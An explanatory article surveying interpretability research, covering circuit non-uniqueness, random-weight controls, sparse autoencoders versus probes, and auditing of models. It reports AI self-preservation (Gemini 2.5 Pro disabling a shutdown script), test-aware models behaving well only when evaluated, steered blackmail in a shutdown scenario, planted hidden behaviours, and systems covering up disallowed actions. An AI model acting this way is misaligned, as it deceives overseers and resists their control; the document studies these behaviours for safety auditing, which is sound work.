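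The main reply is that the text can be useful without being an explanation. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that writing out the reasoning improves answers but does not necessarily show what happens inside the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed explicitly treated chains of thought as a way to interpret models. It recommends checking chains of thought against the network, for example with activation patching, before using them for important decisions.

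The two positions are compatible if people use the text to find passages worth examining and then trace the computation behind them. But the argument that models need to write their reasoning down is getting weaker. Davies and Bearman report that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could, and is much better at controlling what its chains contain when told to. They recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to the raw chains and enough architectural detail to check whether a model still needs to write its reasoning down.

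## Can an explanation pass the tests and still be wrong?

Like a model's written reasoning, an explanation built from activations and interventions can be wrong, even if it passes the usual tests. A different explanation may pass them equally well, or the same method may give equally good results on a network that has learned nothing.

### Eighty-five circuits for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for rival explanations by listing every candidate, which is possible only in tiny networks. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output.

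They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and kept the 85 that always gave the right output. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates and searching for neurons that could act as each gate. A match passed only if every swap, in which a neuron's activation was copied from one run into another, changed the network's output exactly as changing the gate's value would change the algorithm's output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

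Some of these explanations don't really conflict. For a similar network, the paper lists two readings that differ only in the last gate, which is "not P" in one and "Q and not P" in the other, where P and Q are the gate's inputs. These differ only when P and Q are both 0, and no input to the network produces that combination. Two of the algorithms that passed for this network, "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))", use the same neurons, and swapping the labels 0 and 1 on those neurons makes the algorithms identical. Other matches do conflict, because they place the same gate in different neurons.

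As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit reading. Training a network on up to four gates at once lowered both counts, presumably because it had less spare capacity. Adding noise to the training inputs nearly halved the number of circuits but more than doubled the total number of readings. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not narrow the options to one.

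Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so it is unclear how far this result applies to them. Language models use the same neurons for a huge number of tasks, which should reduce the number of valid circuits. Researchers also usually compare logits across many prompts, which is a stricter test than checking a single 0 or 1. But language models are much larger, which could allow more valid circuits. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few small layers alone.

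### Two copies of one signal

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an even smaller example. A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy X, and the output is "A or B", so it always equals X. Suppose ablating a neuron sets it to 0.

| | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | X = 0, A held at 1 | X = 0, B held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
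| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three circuits give the right outputs, so each has perfect faithfulness. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the only one that describes the whole network and leaves a tie between the other two. No general preference for simplicity can break this tie, because A and B are interchangeable.

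Interventions can distinguish between the circuits. If A is held at 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Holding B at 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. The completeness score described earlier would also reveal the problem. Méloux and colleagues scored their 85 circuits only on what each does alone, so a test of this kind might eliminate many of them. They recommend stricter criteria that also account for what a circuit leaves out.

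In a large network, however, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. A second route may work only in some contexts, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

### What counts as a circuit

The number of circuits in a network also depends on how "circuit" is defined. Méloux and colleagues count any part of the network that connects inputs to outputs, even if no one can say what it does. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* requires a small subset of components and weights that accounts for much of a behaviour and matches an algorithm people can understand. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe circuits as the task-specific algorithms themselves. Under that definition, two sets of neurons that carry out the same algorithm could be one circuit, whereas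 Méloux and colleagues would count two.

Researchers still tend to write about "the circuit" for a task. Méloux and colleagues give examples from several well-known papers, including the one on indirect objects in GPT-2 small. Sharkey and colleagues note a similar problem with "feature", which refers to several different ideas, so many researchers call the entries in a learned dictionary "latents" instead.

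*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* makes the idea of a circuit more precise by testing whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains unnecessary parts. Of the six published circuits tested, those that researchers had built into a model by hand fitted the ideal, but those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria only to varying degrees. Whether a discovered component counts as a circuit therefore depends on which criteria one uses and how strictly one applies them.

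### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. A scan measures so many places that some will seem to respond by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability needs a similar control, in which researchers apply the same method to networks that cannot contain the mechanism they are looking for. The simplest kind has the same design as the real network but random weights. If a researcher tries $B$ random networks, the p-value is

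$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, a real network that beats them all gets a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. If even one random network does as well, the p-value is 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper tries this on probes. One set of probes used the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, to tell whether film reviews were positive. At every layer, they did much better than guessing but not significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Even in a random network, each word has its own consistent vector, so a probe can learn that "terrible" goes with bad reviews. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random versions only in BERT's middle layers.

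### Readable features from random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of control on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained the autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages were the ones that activated the feature.

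In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained models, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. The autoencoder also often rebuilt both sets of activations with similar accuracy. In another control, each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, and the description scores fell almost to chance. Giving each token a consistent vector was apparently enough to produce features that a language model could describe.

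The number of different tokens that activate a feature was more informative. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Features in random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens. A feature that fires on "court" can be described accurately in either kind of model, but the description does not show that the model learned anything about courts. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders succeed on trained models. They do not conclude that autoencoders fail on those models.

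In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, each feature had a random direction that stayed fixed during training. In another, training could adjust each feature's activation threshold but nothing else about which inputs activated it. In a third, each direction could move only a limited distance from its random starting point.

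| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These differences are small, but the third version is less random than it sounds. Training can turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, so it can account for more than a third of the direction's squared length. That could be enough to learn something useful, and this was the version that matched the fully trained autoencoder's interpretability.

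A test on artificial data is harder to dismiss because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues made activations with 100 dimensions by combining 3,200 features, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder they tried explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all common ones. This is a problem for finding intermediate steps, since a concept like Texas is rare in ordinary text.

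### One neuron, three subjects

A description may also fit the text that researchers used but fail on other text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. (These "neurons" are numbers in the layer's output vector, not units inside an MLP layer.) With questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. With sentences from Wikipedia, it seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that begin with a date. With sentences from novels, the top examples described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

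Across four collections of text, the neurons examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of randomly chosen sets. Since the rate was about the same for random directions, the 80% figure is not good evidence that the neurons mean something.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to how BERT arranges sentences in its vector space. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest along any direction are therefore likely to lie near each other and have something in common, even if the direction has no meaning. They recommend testing every interpretation on several collections.

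Tigges and colleagues' 2026 work on neurons is less exposed to this error, because they also traced what caused a neuron's strong activations and which later neurons used them. Even so, testingthewaters argues that it matters which documents the results came from, because interpretability is meant to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Besides the tests mentioned earlier, the post suggests testing "glitch" tokens, which make models behave strangely, and documents that developers emphasise late in training, such as a model's constitution. The post contains no experiments, so it identifies a gap in the evidence but doesn't show that the descriptions fail.

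### Switching on an unused path

Interventions protect against some of these mistakes, but they can introduce others. Researchers often patch only part of an activation vector, such as the part along one direction. Makelov and colleagues show that this can change the network's answer through a pathway it does not normally use.

Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes the three hidden numbers $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. The first hidden number has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so only the third carries $x$ to the output.

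Suppose we run the network on 1, which gives the hidden numbers $(1, 0, 1)$, and patch in activations from a run on 5, which gives $(5, 0, 5)$. We patch only along the direction halfway between the first and second numbers. This raises their sum from 1 to 5 and divides the increase equally between them. The hidden numbers become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

The patch produced this output by using a difference in a number that affects nothing to switch on a number that is normally zero. The direction still appears to carry the input, because the output is correct for an input of 5.

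MLP layers have many directions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations have no effect. Makelov and colleagues patched one such layer on the indirect-object task to try to make the model choose the wrong name. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened its preference for the right one, but patching the most effective single direction they found cut the logit difference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of this direction that has no effect by itself, the cut fell to 13.5%.

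A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Patching it cut the difference by 140.7%, so on average the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. The cut was still 127.5% after Makelov and colleagues removed the ineffective part of the direction. They consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the problem, and suggest that unused paths explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing weights that do not seem to store it.

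### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the search method that found the direction in the MLP layer. They consider the unused path a fact about how the network represents things, and accept that a network may have several correct descriptions. They add that patching the direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued in the original paper that a model often combines several weak signals, and that three components with effects this large would together reverse the answer.

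Wu and colleagues also apply the check to the toy network's third number, which does carry the signal. Removing the ineffective part of that direction lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so the check seems to reject a correct explanation. But the output drops because the removal also shortens the direction. If we restore the direction to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do when they define a patch, the output returns to 5. The same happens with the misleading direction, so the check cannot identify it in the toy network. This makes the large drop in GPT-2 suggestive rather than conclusive.

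Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the three hidden numbers can swap the two directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP layer with the residual stream, which they consider much less natural. The remaining disagreement is largely about the purpose of an explanation. Either path can be used to control the output, but explaining why the model wrote "Mary" requires identifying the path it used.

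### What the replies can settle

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept any explanation that predicts or controls what the network does, instead of demanding a single one. It would then not matter that two readings of an XOR circuit disagree about a combination that never occurs. Testing new predictions would also reveal the flaws in the song-title description of neuron 221 and in the circuit that contains only one of two copies. Such tests are less useful for detecting an unused path, because the misleading direction correctly predicts the result of the patch that found it. To rule out an unused path, researchers also have to check whether the part that affects the output varies without intervention.

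Researchers can accept several descriptions that differ only in form. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where two formulations of mechanics use different quantities but predict the same motions. Researchers cannot accept both "A only" and "B only" in this way, because the two make opposite predictions when A is held at 1. If researchers cannot tell such explanations apart, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them.

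Random baselines can show that a score does not depend on what the network learned, but they cannot show which of several successful explanations is right. All 85 XOR circuits compute the function perfectly, so comparing them with random networks would not show which one is right. A baseline also controls only for what it randomises. Random weights test whether the model's training mattered, and a partly random autoencoder tests whether the autoencoder's training did, but neither tests whether a description holds on new text.

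Some of these controls take only one extra forward pass, but others take more compute because the method itself needs training. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 chip to train each autoencoder, so training twenty for a single layer would take about ten days on the same chip.

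## Are the explanations good enough to predict or audit behaviour?

Researchers can avoid some arguments about which explanation is right by testing whether the explanations help with practical tasks. If a dictionary of features contains the concepts a model uses, it should help people recognise a harmful request, change how the model behaves, or find out what someone has trained it to do. It also has to do this better than simpler tools, or there is little reason to use it.

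### Autoencoders against plain classifiers

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made such a comparison in 2025. The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts that used jailbreaks, and the test used different jailbreaks from the training data. The cheap tool was a linear probe, which gives every number in an activation $h$ a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

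The alternative was a sparse probe, which does the same with the activations $f_i$ of a small set $S$ of autoencoder features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i + b$$

*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* explains why the team expected a sparse probe to handle new jailbreaks better than a linear probe. A linear probe can exploit any accidental pattern in its training examples. If most of the harmful prompts were long, for instance, it might partly learn to measure length and then miss short ones. A sparse probe is limited to a few readable features, so it should have less opportunity to do this.

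The linear probes were nearly perfect and outperformed the sparse probes. One likely weakness, according to the same write-up, is that features often fail to fire on text that fits their description. Feature absorption would cause this, and a probe that relied on a feature for poisons could then miss arsenic. The team gave autoencoder research a lower priority as a result.

Linear probes were already close to perfect, so sparse ones had almost no room to do better. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, chose settings where detecting a concept is difficult, since readable features should help most there. Autoencoders did win on some datasets, but adding them to ordinary methods did not consistently beat ordinary methods alone. The researchers admit in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they had wanted autoencoders to win. They repeatedly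 found promising results, but the advantage disappeared each time they found a strong enough simple method to compare with.

Tests like these start from a concept that somebody has already named and collected examples of. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says that autoencoders do worse than simple tools on such tasks but are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example. Researchers studying why models make things up came across features that seemed to fire on people and things the model knew facts about. Changing these features could make a model invent an answer instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to a simple question. Someone training a probe for this would first have had to suspect that models keep track of what they recognise.

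### Neurons as ready-made tools

A model's own neurons can be used without a dictionary or labelled examples. In their second study of November 2026, Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to pick neurons for a task, based on the passages that activate them most, automatically written descriptions, and the words the J-lens gives for their output.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search and similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is roughly as expected, because the classifiers learn from examples of the text they have to detect. Neurons are therefore most useful where such examples are scarce, as with a kind of misuse for which nobody has collected any yet.

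The same neurons can also steer a model. Each one writes along a fixed vector $v$, so researchers can add that vector to the residual stream themselves:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Shone and Dunlap found that this worked about as well as trained steering methods. It is good news for anyone who wants a cheap way to control a model, but weaker evidence that they understand it. A vector can push a model towards refusing a request without being what normally makes it refuse, much as Makelov and colleagues' patches could change an answer through an unused path.

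Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. In the test with 68 adapters described earlier, they added 14 percentage points to Claude's success rate when it could already exaggerate the change that fine-tuning had made. This is the fairest measure of their value, because exaggerating the change requires access to the model's internals but no account of what any neuron does. Comparing each neuron with its earlier version also requires the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

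### Two features for "green"

An explanation of a feature should let someone predict the effect of changing that feature. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two transcoder features that are hard to tell apart by the usual descriptions, because both fire on the word "green", mostly in code, and both make words for green more likely. On a prompt about the colour of grass, suppressing one of them changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

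The two features differ in which later features they connect to. The researchers ranked these connections by weight, adjusted for how often the two connected features are active together. The ineffective feature leads mainly to features for hex codes, the six-character codes programmers use for colours, while the effective one leads to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The researchers therefore expected the ineffective feature to matter when the model was asked for the hex value of green. When they suppressed it on that question, the answer changed from the code for green to the code for blue. This result is more convincing than the original observation because the researchers derived the question from the explanation.

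They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group only one feature could change the answer to a particular prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the right feature first, and 1 means it always ranked that feature last, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What Opus 4.7 could see about each feature | Average score |
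|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The first row is the most striking because examples of activating text, the standard way to describe a feature, were barely better than guessing. Connections helped, but the sample has only ten groups. If the groups count equally, moving the right feature from last place to first in one group changes the average by 0.1, more than the 0.076 gained by adding connections to the activating text.

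The researchers also tried the method on a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Of several features related to desperation, only one connected to features for acting on it, while the others connected to features for talking about it. Strengthening that one made the model resort to blackmail, but strengthening the others had no effect. An auditor with limited time would know which feature to watch, though the experiment doesn't show that the model would ever activate it strongly enough to cause blackmail without intervention.

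### Reading models that were trained to misbehave

Researchers test auditing methods on models they have trained to have a known fault, because nobody can check a method's answer when the real fault is hidden. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes two such models. One had learned to please the biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and the J-lens showed "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

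The researchers knew what they were looking for. "Secretly" would probably stand out to anyone in a list of words from a coding task, but an auditor who did not know about the training could easily overlook "bias". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a more realistic benchmark, in which AI agents have to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents that could read activations through natural language autoencoders did better than agents with the baseline tools, and could succeed even without seeing the data that made the model misbehave.

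Both methods have also found signs of unstated test awareness in models that nobody had trained to misbehave. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, text descriptions of its activations showed that it sometimes took a situation to be a test without saying so. The J-lens showed words like "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests. Removing these representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown, so the original test results had been too favourable.

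Anthropic's researchers also derived a new training method from their account of the J-space. If a model reasons through representations of things it might say, then teaching it what to say when interrupted should change what it does even without an interruption. They trained a model to state ethical principles when it was interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved measurably in the same situations without the interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens, and removing those representations undid most of the improvement. The effect of removing them favours the researchers' account over the more ordinary explanation that practice at stating principles makes a model follow them, whatever happens in the J-space.

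### A sign is easier to find than an absence

In all these audits, the auditors looked for something and found it, but people deciding whether to release a model often want assurance that it contains no hidden aim.

Suppose that one model in ten hides a certain behaviour. A method finds a sign of it in 60% of those models, and gives a false alarm in 2% of the rest. If the method finds a sign, the chance that the model has the behaviour rises from 10% to

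$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.02} \approx 77\%$$

If it finds nothing, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.98} \approx 4\%$$

The method misses two in five cases, so a negative result is poor evidence that nothing is wrong, though a positive result is still a very good reason to investigate. To reduce the chance of a problem after a negative result to one in a thousand, with the same rate of false alarms, the method would have to find about 99% of cases.

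When the lens shows a sign, researchers can also test it by removing the representation and checking whether the behaviour goes away, as they did with "fake" and "fictional". They can't run this test if the lens shows nothing. Similarly, a feature for deception in an attribution graph would give researchers something to investigate, but they could infer little from its absence about the influence that comes from error nodes.

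Looking more often helps less than one might hope. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda from July 2025, suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful alongside other techniques. Take this to mean that a method never sees one concept in ten and sees each of the others on 90% of occasions. The chance of missing a given concept on all of $n$ occasions is then

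$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1^{\,n}$$

The chance of a miss here is 19% for one occasion and about 10% for ten, and it never falls below 10%, however long anyone watches. The J-lens has blind spots of this kind because it has no direction for a concept that needs several tokens. Researchers also don't know the miss rate for real hidden aims, because they can measure misses only on faults they planted.

Behavioural tests have the same problem. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making models forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead. A low score on hacking questions would have suggested that the knowledge was gone, so even partial evidence from the models' internals was useful because it contradicted that result.

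Tom McGrath, a co-author of Goodfire's study of neurons, says that something may be present even if the J-lens does not show it, and that an audit needs a stronger guarantee, according to ZURB's *You can see inside the model now you still can't trust it*. Nanda, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, goes further. He sees no realistic prospect of understanding a model well enough to give the "robust guarantees" that some people want from interpretability.

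### DeepMind gives up on the whole machine

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and had turned to what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team now picks a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI, finds a similar task to study in today's models, and tries the simplest methods first.

One reason was disappointment with the field's progress, including its own. The reconstruction errors of feature dictionaries persisted, and self-repair made the results of interventions hard to interpret. Networks designed to be readable were too expensive to build at the size of the leading models. Those models increasingly worked through long chains of thought and calls to outside tools, which most existing methods could not handle. The other reason was that models had begun to do things worth investigating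 directly.

The team's main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing tests and behaving well in them. Lindsey's team compared activations from a single pair of prompts, one that suggested a test and one that suggested a real user. Subtracting the difference from the model's activations raised the rate to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better. The method did not require knowing how the model recognised a test, though the researchers did have to make sure that the bad behaviour was not a side effect of the subtraction.

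DeepMind investigated another case without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looks like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they added an instruction that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

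Stand-in tasks can mislead too. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write about lying. It could do very well on a benchmark but fail on a model with a real strategy of deception. The team still thinks ambitious work should continue as one bet among several, but wants to judge it by what it achieves on tasks instead of by how closely it reconstructs activations.

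Critics object to that last condition. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability has overhead that methods ignoring a model's internals avoid, so if both compete on the same tasks, research will survive for beating the simple methods rather than for producing understanding. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories in advance and consider only plans that would produce results within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps. DeepMind does allow research driven by curiosity, but aims to check after about two weeks whether it has produced results.

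Lindsey had been wary of setting objective tasks too early and preferred to use them as a final check. A year later, Anthropic's team had made a similar shift. Lindsey's reasons include the worry that models now do more reasoning without writing it down, and real incidents in which Claude and other systems directed cyber exploits at people and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators needed to know what a model had represented when it acted, and could not wait for a complete account of its mechanisms.

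### Would readable neurons revive the larger aim?

Cammarata thinks the outlook for understanding whole networks may be far better than he had feared. If most neurons are readable, as he argues, researchers can go back to studying a network's own neurons and circuits, and AI agents could run more of the experiments than any human team could.

This would address some of DeepMind's reasons better than others. Researchers who read the original neurons don't use a dictionary, so they avoid reconstruction error, and automation reduces the labour. But backup parts still take over when someone removes a neuron, and labelling every neuron doesn't shorten a task that runs through thousands of tokens and several tools.

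One researcher called the essay the most important AI paper of the year, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in MIT Technology Review. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while his company was discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it.

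Potts and Hilton, the two critics quoted earlier, doubt that it changes much. Hilton also wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. There would be much less reason for these doubts if agents could use neurons to predict when a model will cheat on a coding task or hide a mistake. The adapter audits come closest so far, but the behaviours in them were narrow and had been planted.
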